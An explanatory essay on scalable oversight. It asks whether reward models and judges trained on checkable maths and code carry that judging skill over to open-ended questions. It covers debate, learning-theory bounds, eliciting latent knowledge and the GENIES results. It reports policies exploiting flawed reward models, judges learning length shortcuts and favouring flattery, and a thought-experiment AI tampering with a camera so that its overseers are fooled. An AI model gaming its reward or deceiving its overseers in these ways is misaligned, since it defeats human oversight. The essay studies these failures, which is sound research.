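# Whether judging skill learned on verifiable questions transfers to unverifiable ones

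## Judges, ground truth and the questions that lack it

In AI development, a judge is a model or person that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Judges grade benchmark answers and rank candidate answers, but their most consequential use is in training. A judge whose scores serve as a training signal is called a reward model, and the model that writes the answers and learns from the scores is called the policy. If the judge makes a systematic error, the policy tends to learn it. Developers can train judges reliably only where someone knows the right answer, mainly in mathematics, code and factual questions. They also want to use judges for tasks such as long plans, research proposals and moral questions. Researchers don't yet know whether skill gained on questions with known answers carries over to these tasks.

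Suppose one proposed solution to the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is x = 2 and x = 3, and another is x = 1 and x = 6. A judge can check them by substituting the numbers into the left side. Both 2 and 3 make it zero, while 1 makes it 2 and 6 makes it 12, so the first solution is correct. A judge has no such check when comparing two plans for merging a pair of hospitals. One plan might close the smaller emergency department in the first year and spend the savings on intensive care, while the other keeps both departments open and merges only the laboratories and purchasing. Experienced administrators could well disagree about which plan is better.

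An answer's ground truth is a label that does not depend on the opinion of the judge being trained. A question is verifiable if someone can easily check its answers against ground truth, with a reference answer, a test or a proof checker. It is unverifiable if no such check exists when the judge must decide.

Developers often don't need a learned judge for verifiable questions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the reward model with a verification function, so the policy (the model being trained) earns a reward only when its answer passes. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), a program is attractive because it returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas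 a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit.

Even a program checks only what it was written to test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the response labels those examples correctly. A response can therefore pass without containing the rule. The paper proposes correcting for such errors by auditing some of the responses and labelling whether they are correct, so an automatic check may itself need ground truth from another source.

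Judging answers that cannot be checked is a problem of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervision that stays reliable once models reach and pass broadly human-level performance. In the paper's example, a group of people without medical training tries to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more research than any clinician has read, including a good deal that has been debunked, and the group is not allowed to consult doctors or the literature. A judge trained on a source domain, such as mathematics, would help such a group if its training transferred, that is, if it made the judge better at judging the target domain, medical advice.

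### How labels train a judge

A scalar judge outputs only a number. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, each pair with a label for the better one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard loss from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the probability that answer i beats answer j be

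P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

Write each strength as e raised to a score r, then divide top and bottom by the strength of i. The result is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters; adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs,

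loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

Suppose the judge gives the correct solution of the equation a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 1. The gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training then raises the correct solution's score relative to the wrong one's, more strongly than it would if the judge already had the order right. The loss is calculated the same way for mathematics, where the label can come from ground truth, and for hospital plans, where it has to be a preference label, a record of which answer some person or model preferred.

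A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, and its training looks more like RLVR. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to read a question with two answers, reason about them, and name the better one. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Judges of this type often change their verdict when the answers swap places, so in a stricter version the reward is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders.

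The analysis has no label, so training shapes it indirectly, by comparing several attempts at the same case. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, draw eight attempts, subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If right verdicts earned 1 and wrong ones 0, and six of the eight were right, each right attempt would count +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training would then make the reasoning behind the right verdicts more likely, even if that reasoning was flawed.

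Liu and colleagues use a graded reward. Their judges give marks from 0 to 9, and the reward falls with the square of the error, so a judge that answers 4 where the label is 7 still gets 72/81, or about 0.89. The experiment treats the marks of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth, so a judge can score perfectly by agreeing with gpt-oss-120b even where that model is mistaken.

### Debate and the supply of labels

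Debate is a method for helping a judge decide a question it could not settle alone. Two models, often two copies of the same one, argue about an answer, and the judge picks a winner. Each side is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one version in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One player solves a mathematics problem, the other attacks the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

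Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges are less accurate with one adviser than with two opposing debaters when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Kenton and colleagues, cites Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) for the finding that debate without training the debaters helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

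Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's weights frozen while the players improved. A co-trained judge keeps learning while the policies it judges are in training. The reason to keep updating the judge is that the arguments it evaluates change during training. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), on detecting scam videos by debate, notes that a judge trained only on a teacher model's arguments may meet different ones once a trained debater takes over. It therefore splits the training videos in two, trains a debater on each half, and has each debater produce arguments about the half it has not seen. The judge then learns from arguments like those it will face, and every video still has a reference label.

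That last condition is the hardest to meet. New arguments are useful for training the judge only if something other than the judge determines which side was right; otherwise, training teaches the judge to agree with whatever persuaded it. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment at OpenAI that trained a judge together with two solvers. One solver had to argue convincingly for a right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge had to tell them apart. The experiment used grade-school mathematics because it had labels for the correct answers, which were needed to check whether each solver had done its task.

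Another advantage of mathematics is that one reference answer can label every new solution the policy produces to a question. A preference label covers only the two answers compared, so someone has to make new comparisons when the policy starts to write differently. The benchmark section that Whitehouse and colleagues use to measure correctness draws on areas where labels are easy to get: exam knowledge, competition mathematics, graduate science, short programs and instructions that a script can check. Kenton and colleagues name open-ended research, summaries of long documents and trade-offs between values as work that lacks ground truth.

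### Why a question may have no check

The hospital plans lack a check for several reasons at once, and the prospects for transfer differ from one reason to the next.

Some questions have a definite answer that is too difficult, expensive or dangerous to establish. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must determine which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records. A team of lawyers could do this, but hiring them would be expensive. How many questions fall into this class depends on the time and money available. Bowman and colleagues put an ordinary reading test into it by allowing five minutes for questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Leike gives the example of whether a human would come to harm during a long series of an AI agent's actions, where carrying out the actions to find out could cause the harm.

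Transfer seems most plausible for questions whose answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. As in mathematics, the judge must decide whether the answer is true, and much of the work is the same, such as redoing calculations and finding unsupported claims. If transfer fails, it will probably be because the judge lacks the ability. For example, a judge that can follow a one-page proof may be unable to keep track of four hundred pages of invoices.

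Other questions are answered too late. The merger's effects will show up in waiting times and death rates, but years after the board has voted. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common version of the argument for research taste, the sense of which projects are worth pursuing. It argues that even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter, which becomes clear only with time. The delay can be long. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it.

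Judging skill would probably transfer only in part to questions whose outcomes arrive late. A judge trained on correctness might catch a merger plan whose budget does not add up, or a forecast that contradicts its own premises. But two plans free of such errors can still turn out very differently, and telling them apart takes knowledge of how hospitals behave, which labels on equations do not contain. The model may have picked up that knowledge from its general training text, and training on mathematics might conceivably teach it to use the knowledge more carefully. Still, the case for transfer is much weaker here than for the company records. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's tests of November 2026 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

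Finally, people may disagree about the standard itself. Two members of the hospital board could accept every forecast in both plans and still vote differently, because one cares most about travel time for patients in outlying villages and the other about survival in intensive care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) formally describes the common practice of collecting comparisons from many people and fitting a single score to them. If 60 of 100 people prefer the first plan, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The correct answer to a factual question gets the same lead if 60 of 100 people choose it, so one cannot tell from the score whether the public is divided or the question is difficult.

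Correctness labels could improve a judge's grasp of the facts behind such a dispute, but they cannot supply the weights, and there is no agreed verdict for a judge to reach by transferring its skill. Kenton and colleagues also raise the practical concern that, without an objective anchor, a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments.

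These distinctions are separate from the more familiar one between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues apply to alignment research. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, but it can still be easy to judge. For example, people can see whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to state the rule they use.

### The share of gain transferred

A judge that does well on open-ended questions may have learned that skill from training on similar questions, not from verifiable ones. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about policies. Models already write well, but direct training on human feedback explains this better than the general skill that some people expect from training on a growing number of verifiable tasks, because humans can grade writing reliably. The J1 judges were trained on 5,000 pairs from mathematics problems and 17,000 from ordinary chat requests,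 so their results on chat don't show how much the mathematics contributed.

Measuring transfer requires testing three versions of the same judge on the same target-domain questions: one untrained, one trained only on the source domain, and one trained on the target domain.

share of gain transferred = (accuracy after source training − untrained accuracy) / (accuracy after target training − untrained accuracy)

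In an invented example, the target domain is a set of difficult medical cases on which a panel of specialists has already ruled. The untrained judge picks the better of two diagnoses 62 per cent of the time. After training on mathematics it reaches 68 per cent, and a copy trained on medical cases reaches 74 per cent. The share of the gain from medical training that mathematics training achieves is (68 − 62) / (74 − 62), or one half. A share of zero would mean that training on mathematics had no effect on medical judgment, and a negative share would mean that it made judgment worse.

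The fraction is unreliable when the accuracies are close together. Accuracies of 62, 63 and 64 also give one half, but a one-point error in the middle figure could put it anywhere from zero to one. The rule for counting a verdict as correct must also be the same throughout. On one benchmark, Whitehouse and colleagues credit a judge only if it is right in both orders of the answers, so independent coin flips would score 25 per cent rather than 50. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters scored 32.3 per cent under this rule.

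The performance gap recovered, another figure in the literature, looks similar but measures something different. Kenton and colleagues report peak accuracies of 72.63 per cent for a policy trained with the judge alone, 74.74 with debate and 77.30 with RLVR, so debate recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points between the judge alone and RLVR, about 45 per cent. All three policies were trained and tested on mathematics, so the figure compares sources of reward within one subject. It also measures the policy's answers rather than the judge's verdicts.

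The transfer formula needs target labels, both to measure accuracy on the target and to train on it, but unverifiable questions lack them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure generalisation directly without a way to evaluate performance on the true task. Experimenters therefore choose target domains where somebody has the labels, and keep those labels out of the source-trained judge's training. If answers are expensive to check, they can pay specialists to do it, and if outcomes take a long time to arrive, they can use old cases whose results are known. Where people dispute the standard, the formula measures how far the judge moves towards the views of whichever group supplied the labels.

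## What correctness labels teach a judge and what they leave open

A correctness label shows which answer was right but not why. Any rule that picks the right answers in the training data therefore fits the labels equally well. Two such rules can disagree on every pair of hospital plans even though they agree on every pair of mathematics solutions, and more mathematics of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

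### A shortcut that beats the real check

Training on verifiable questions can even favour a rule that works worse on unverifiable ones. Suppose a judge can choose between two answers either by checking the reasoning for mistakes or by picking the longer derivation. Checking the reasoning is right 80 per cent of the time on any subject. Picking the longer derivation is right 90 per cent of the time in mathematics, perhaps because wrong solutions tend to skip steps, but only 50 per cent of the time in policy advice.

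Out of 1,000 labelled pairs from mathematics, the shortcut gets 900 right and the real check gets 800, so training on these pairs selects the shortcut. The judge then scores 90 per cent on new mathematics problems, and the training appears to have worked. But the judge scores 50 per cent on policy advice, where the real check would have scored 80 per cent.

The judge could learn both rules and combine them, but it would still pick the same answers as a judge that knows only the shortcut. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the judge weights each rule in proportion to the log of its odds of being right. The weights are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the real check and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the shortcut. When the rules disagree, the judge therefore prefers the longer derivation by 0.81, though with less confidence than the shortcut-only judge.

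Adding other verifiable subjects can fix this. Suppose the developers add two subjects, each with as many pairs as mathematics, in which the shortcut is right 50 and 40 per cent of the time. The shortcut's average accuracy falls to (90 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 60 per cent, while the real check's stays at 80. Training now selects the real check, and the judge reaches 80 per cent on policy advice. But if mathematics supplied 80 per cent of the pairs and the other subjects 10 per cent each, the shortcut would average 72 + 5 + 4 = 81 per cent, and training would select it again.

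Training on varied subjects does not remove every bad rule. A judge that can tell subjects apart could go by length in mathematics and use the real check elsewhere. This rule scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in each of the other two subjects, and its average of 83 beats the real check alone. The labels don't determine whether the judge will go by length or use the real check on policy advice.

A shortcut that works in every verifiable subject is even harder to remove. Verifiable questions have definite answers, so right answers to them usually commit to a definite conclusion. If preferring the more definite answer were right 85 per cent of the time in mathematics, code and factual questions alike, a judge would learn that preference instead of the real check, however many such subjects the developers added. The preference could then mislead the judge on a policy question, where the better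 adviser may be the one who admits that the evidence is limited.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, report that a judge they were training to evaluate mathematics, code and logic learned a shortcut. They had inadvertently taken all the correct solutions from Google's Gemini models and all the incorrect ones from Xiaomi's MiMo models, and Gemini wrote longer, more detailed answers. The judge's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced set of held-out cases stopped improving. Its written analyses did not reveal the problem because they still looked like careful discussions of mathematics. Accuracy improved again once the researchers rebalanced the data so that length and style no longer correlated with correctness. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even if every label had been accurate, the judge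 would still have learned the wrong rule.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a general result on when training in one domain helps in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a function that labels them. For a judge, an input is a question with two answers, and the label identifies the better one. Take the class of all rules that the judge might learn. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, every rule h in the class satisfies

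target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is the share of source pairs that h gets wrong, which developers can measure with their correctness labels.

Two rules in the class may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other. The distance between the source and target domains, ½d, is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of rules. Measuring it requires no labels, because it compares the rules only with each other.

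The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with the best single rule, h\*. Wherever h is wrong in the target domain, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the target domain than in the source domain, and in the source domain they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

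The bound guarantees little in the worked example. If the class contains only the real check and the shortcut, again with independent mistakes, they disagree on 26 per cent of mathematics pairs and 50 per cent of policy pairs, so ½d is 0.24. The best single rule is the real check, which has an error of 0.2 in each domain, so λ is 0.4. The bound on policy error is then 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.74 for the shortcut and 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.84 for the real check. Both bounds are valid, since the actual errors are 0.5 and 0.2, but the worse rule has the lower bound. Because ½d and λ are the same for every rule in the class, choosing the rule with the lowest bound means choosing the one with the lowest source error, which is how training selected the shortcut.

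The bound also shows why more subjects help. If the source is an equal mixture of mathematics and the two added subjects, the rules disagree on 44 per cent of source pairs and ½d falls to 0.06. The bound becomes 0.66 for the real check and 0.86 for the shortcut, so it correctly favours the real check. Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to several sources and find that the bound can be much tighter when a mixture resembles the target better than any single source does.

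A real judge is a language model, which can learn an enormous class of rules. That class probably contains two rules that agree on all of mathematics and disagree on all of policy advice. In that case ½d is 1, and the bound is useless because no error can exceed 1. Distances can be large even between similar domains. Ben-David and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise positive product reviews, and estimated the distance between domains from how easily another classifier could tell them apart. For book and clothing reviews, the distance alone was well above one half. The bound was still a fair guide to how sources compare, because classifiers trained on more distant sources made more errors on the target.

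Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a judge from another domain. They ignored λ for product reviews, where it was small because the same words tend to express praise whether the product is a book or a coat.

For questions of value, λ may be large. The theory allows fractional labels, so if 60 of 100 people prefer the first hospital plan, its label is 0.6 and a verdict in its favour has an error of 0.4, the lowest any verdict can have. If the whole target domain were this divided, λ would be at least 0.4 whatever the judge had learned.

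Taking the majority's view as the label removes that floor. Then λ depends on whether a single rule can be accurate in mathematics and also match the majority's values. A small class of rules may not contain one that does both, while a large class almost certainly will, because a rule in it can treat each subject separately. But that flexibility also makes the distance large, so a more flexible judge tends to have a lower λ and a larger ½d.

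### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

When people supply the labels, a judge can fit them in every domain by predicting what the labeller would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem through a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. The system then carries out actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since it forecasts the altered video correctly.

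The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
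- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases people's beliefs are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ when tampering can't be detected on video. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator then answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

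A judge of hospital plans could make the same mistake by predicting which plan a panel would vote for instead of working out which would serve patients better. Labels from a proof checker offer some protection, because the checker rejects invalid proofs even when people find them persuasive. A judge that only predicts people's opinions does badly on such proofs.

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar improvement to their own training data. Someone who secretly tampers with the camera can label the case truthfully even though other people watching would be fooled. Such labels rule out the simple human simulator, but not a better one that predicts what a person would conclude after considering every trick the operator might have thought of. The equivalent in mathematics is a judge that predicts the opinion of an extremely careful expert. Such a judge would be useful for many policy questions,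 but it would fail on answers whose flaws even a careful expert would miss, and a model more capable than its overseers could produce many of those.

#### Whether simplicity favours honesty

If both reporters fit the data equally well, the outcome depends on which one training tends to find. The direct translator seems to have the advantage of being simpler. It needs only a way to express a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalising complexity.

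Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator's complexity depends only on people, whereas the direct translator's grows with the gap between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the predictor represented the vault as a vast number of atoms, the rule for translating that representation into "the diamond is in the room" could be more complicated than a model of a person. The translator's complexity has no obvious upper limit.

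Penalising computation gives the direct translator a better chance, because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to interpret the video afresh. But if the training cases need only easy inferences, the human simulator can make them with little computation, and translating a large predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more hopeful than penalising complexity, and they cannot rule out a dataset with inferences hard enough to favour the direct translator.

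Developers might also compare answers across cases. If two scenes were almost identical but the tampering was obvious in only one, a human simulator would report it only in that one, and people might notice the discrepancy. A more elaborate simulator could give consistent answers. It is an open question whether that would take more computation than honest translation.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. If it was already much simpler and faster than the direct translator, it would remain so with this change.

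Simplicity is even harder to apply to judges built from language models. These models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they already contain much of what they need to predict people's opinions, and becoming a human simulator would take little added complexity. But they may also have learned to represent whether a statement is true, in which case becoming a direct translator would take little as well. Without a measure of how much complexity each would add, simplicity doesn't favor either one.

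Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one conceivable situation in which it fails. Their thought experiment therefore shows that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. The essay *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes testing this experimentally, with translation as an example.

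### What reward models learned in GENIES

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this question with reward models in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 "distribution shifts", each a pair of source and target domains with known answers in both. Their main judge was LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned to give a higher score to whichever response followed an instruction better.

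Judging skill appeared to transfer well between ordinary subjects. A judge trained on Python programming reached 84 per cent accuracy on questions about US history, and one trained on easy visual puzzles reached 75 per cent on much harder ones. But these results do not show which rule the judges had learned, because several rules would have led to the same verdicts.

Clymer and colleagues therefore designed other targets on which the rules would favor different responses. In a simplified version of one case, the responder is instructed to name an animal that barks and not to write in capitals, but would receive $100 for using them. Judges trained on ordinary instructions often preferred responses that disobeyed the instruction to get the money. Others preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one, or answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

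Clymer and colleagues trained the judge on an ordinary subject with checkable answers and tested it on one of these targets, in eight different combinations. Their accuracies are enough to calculate the share of the gain that transferred. The untrained baseline picks whichever response is more predictable under the original language model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained (%) | Trained on source (%) | Trained on target (%) | Share of gain transferred |
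|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visual puzzles | Flattery of the user | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 0.95 |
| Code | Common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 | 0.34 |
| Code | Requests for wrong answers | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 | 0.31 |
| US history | Avoidance of punishment | 53.2 | 52.5 | 99.6 | −0.01 |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 13.8 | 12.4 | 100.0 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobedience | 48.3 | 45.6 | 91.9 | −0.06 |
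| Visual puzzles | Trick questions | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100.0 | −0.37 |
| Mathematics | Personality traits | 87.2 | 65.0 | 100.0 | −1.73 |

The share is close to zero or negative in five of the eight rows. (The last figure looks extreme because the untrained baseline was already within 13 points of the judge trained on the target.) The same language model reached at least 92 per cent on every test when trained on no more than 650 examples from the target domain, so lack of ability does not explain the failures. In most cases, training on the source subject failed to bring out an ability that a small amount of training on the target did.

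The judges' verdicts resembled a preference for predictable text. Across all the shifts, they agreed with the untrained baseline on 70 per cent of target examples but were right on only 66 per cent. There is only weak evidence that the judges learned this preference as a shortcut from the training data, like length in the worked example. The more predictable response was correct in 78 per cent of the source examples for the ordinary shifts, but the judges' reliance on predictability correlated only weakly (0.2) with how well it worked in the source domain. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning instead picks up features common in internet text, such as an agreeable persona, though they consider their evidence for this weak too.

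These judges favoured the kind of text people write. Doing so does not require working out what a particular labeller would believe, so the judges were not necessarily human simulators. As the models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, transfer between ordinary subjects improved, but transfer to the targets designed to expose the wrong rule did not improve on average.

#### Reading the verdict from inside the model

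If a model can represent the right distinction but fine-tuning does not teach it to use that distinction, a probe might still detect it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. The most successful probe in GENIES averages the activations for good responses and for bad responses, then subtracts the bad average from the good one to get a direction. Given a new pair, it picks the response whose activations lie further in that direction.

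Clymer and colleagues compared the methods on 15 difficult shifts. They measured each method's gain in accuracy over the untrained baseline as a percentage of the accuracy of a judge trained on the target. The probe gained 12 per cent and fine-tuning 4 per cent. Matching the judge trained on the target would have required a gain of 48 per cent, so the probe achieved about a quarter of that and fine-tuning about a twelfth.

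Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because fine-tuning did badly on them, so that comparison overstates the probe's advantage. Over all the ordinary shifts, the two methods tied at 7 per cent, and over all the shifts designed to expose wrong rules, the probe led by 14 per cent to 9. Even among the 15 selected shifts, the probe was close to chance or worse on six. Probes seem to help a little, but they do not reliably find the intended rule.

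One of the 15 shifts closely matches the worked example. The better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in testing. The published scores imply that the fine-tuned judge got nearly every test pair wrong, while the probe got about 60 per cent right. The fine-tuned judge still judged by length even when a tenth of its training pairs came from the target domain, possibly because it had memorised the exceptions.

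On most other shifts that Clymer and colleagues tried, six target examples among 650 completely changed the result. So if specialists can supply even a handful of reliable target labels, those labels may help a judge more than thousands of extra mathematics problems.

These figures may not hold for newer judges. They come from scalar judges built on models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and a reasoning judge might notice that an instruction forbids capitals simply by writing the instruction out. But the labels used to train a reasoning judge would still be consistent with more than one rule, as happened with the judge that learned to prefer Gemini's style.

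### The argument from a coarse signal

Li and colleagues nevertheless expect what a model learns from correctness labels to transfer well, because the labels contain so little detail. Suppose a theorem has 1,000 equally good proofs. A model that learns to reproduce one of them must learn which one, which takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, none of it about correctness. A label of correct or incorrect treats all the valid proofs alike. It can supply up to one bit per attempt, all of it about correctness. Checking whether an attempt matches the one chosen proof would supply only about 0.01 bits, because the result is almost always no.

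Li and colleagues state this as a theorem. For any given question, the information a training signal carries about an answer is the sum of two parts: whether the answer is correct, and which of the correct or incorrect answers it is. A correctness label carries only the first. They conclude that what the label teaches is not tied to any one subject or style, and so should carry over to others.

The argument is reasonable as a comparison between training methods. A judge trained to imitate written critiques of proofs has to learn their vocabulary, and one trained with a detailed marking scheme for mathematics has to learn the scheme, but a judge trained on correctness labels doesn't have to learn either.

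But the theorem is about different answers to the same question. It does not cover which feature of an answer the judge uses to predict the label, or whether that feature works on other questions. In the worked example, a judge could learn either the real check or the shortcut from the same coarse label. A coarse label also makes it harder to choose between them, because a single bit can at best halve the number of possible rules. A more detailed label, such as the line where a proof goes wrong, would rule out many more.

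Li and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They argue that a model tends to learn whichever pattern is most efficient to learn, even if its developers did not intend it, and they acknowledge that their theorem alone does not prove this. Their own judge, trained on correctness labels for mathematics, code and logic, learned to rely on length and style. Balancing the data better fixed this, although the labels remained just as coarse.

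Their other evidence for broad transfer includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to reason more briefly in mathematics. The model's reasoning also became shorter in code, instruction following and general questions. This shows that a habit learned in one subject can spread to many. But brevity is a matter of style, and a judge's preference for long answers might spread just as easily.

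They also report that training can work despite a noisy judge. Their judge scored 1,000 responses 16 times each against a list of criteria, and it reached the same verdicts every time for only 24 per cent of the responses. A policy trained on these scores still generalised well, which they attribute to random errors cancelling out. If a judge relied on a shortcut, its errors would not cancel out, because they would favour the same type of answer every time.

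#### What JudgeRLVR measured

Li and colleagues cite *JudgeRLVR* by Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) as direct support. The two papers share an author. According to Li and colleagues, a judge trained only on the correctness of mathematics solutions transferred to code, logic and general reasoning, and outperformed judges trained with rewards specific to those domains. If that account is accurate, this would be strong evidence for transfer between verifiable subjects.

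The experiment did not measure this. Duo and colleagues wanted a model that solves problems accurately without long, rambling reasoning. They took a version of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-30B-A3B and collected 16 attempts at each of a large set of mathematics problems, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. They first trained the model to judge these solutions as correct or incorrect, then used ordinary RLVR to train it to solve problems. The results tables give the accuracy and length of the model's own answers, but not the accuracy of its verdicts in mathematics or any other subject. They also include no comparison with judges trained on domain-specific rewards.

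One comparison bears indirectly on transfer. Duo and colleagues also tested a version that had learned only to judge mathematics, without the later training in solving problems. On five tests outside mathematics, covering graduate science, instruction following, programming, general knowledge and logic puzzles, it answered 77.8 per cent correctly on average, up from 74.5 before it learned to judge, and it improved on all five. A version trained in the ordinary way to solve mathematics problems averaged 73.7.

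Learning to judge mathematics therefore seems to have taught the model something useful in other subjects that learning to solve mathematics did not. The gain is only 3.3 points, and the tables give no margins of error. A model that answers better also doesn't necessarily judge better. It might, for example, have become more careful about following instructions, and the largest improvement, 5.3 points, was on the instruction-following test. All five tests also have checkable answers.

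Testing what Li and colleagues claim would require scoring the mathematics-trained judge's verdicts in these other subjects and calculating the share of gain transferred.

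## Transfer to harder questions and to other verifiable subjects

When the source and target questions both have ground truth, researchers can measure transfer exactly. The smallest step away from the training data is to harder questions in the same subject. Oversight needs at least this kind of transfer, because most of the problems people can label reliably are easy.

### From easy problems to hard ones

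In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to harder questions using MATH, competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained judges on levels 1 to 3 and used them on all five. Most of the judges were process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. The policies were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, and they too had learned from worked solutions only at the easy levels.

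One experiment used the judge to help choose among many attempts at the same problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting counts each attempt in proportion to the judge's score. Weighted voting did better, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5 per cent on a test of 500 problems from all levels. Majority voting over 256 attempts reached at most 46.0 per cent for policies of that size trained on the easy levels, so part of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

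Sun and colleagues also used the judge as a reward model for the smaller policy, but the gain on hard problems was tiny. Before reinforcement learning, their better policy solved 14.9 per cent of the hard problems. Rewarding it for correct final answers to easy problems raised this to 15.3 per cent. Adding hard problems, with rewards from the judge alone, raised it to 16.0 per cent. The published percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the policy went from 39 correct answers to 40 and then 42. Over the same three stages, its accuracy on easy problems rose from 44.1 to 50.8 and then 53.8 per cent. The voting results are much better evidence that the judges were useful on hard problems.

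The same approach worked in programming. A judge trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. The chosen programs were fully correct for 10.7 per cent of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0 per cent when the model wrote only its most likely program. At competition level, the judge's choices solved three out of 100 problems, compared with one for the model alone.

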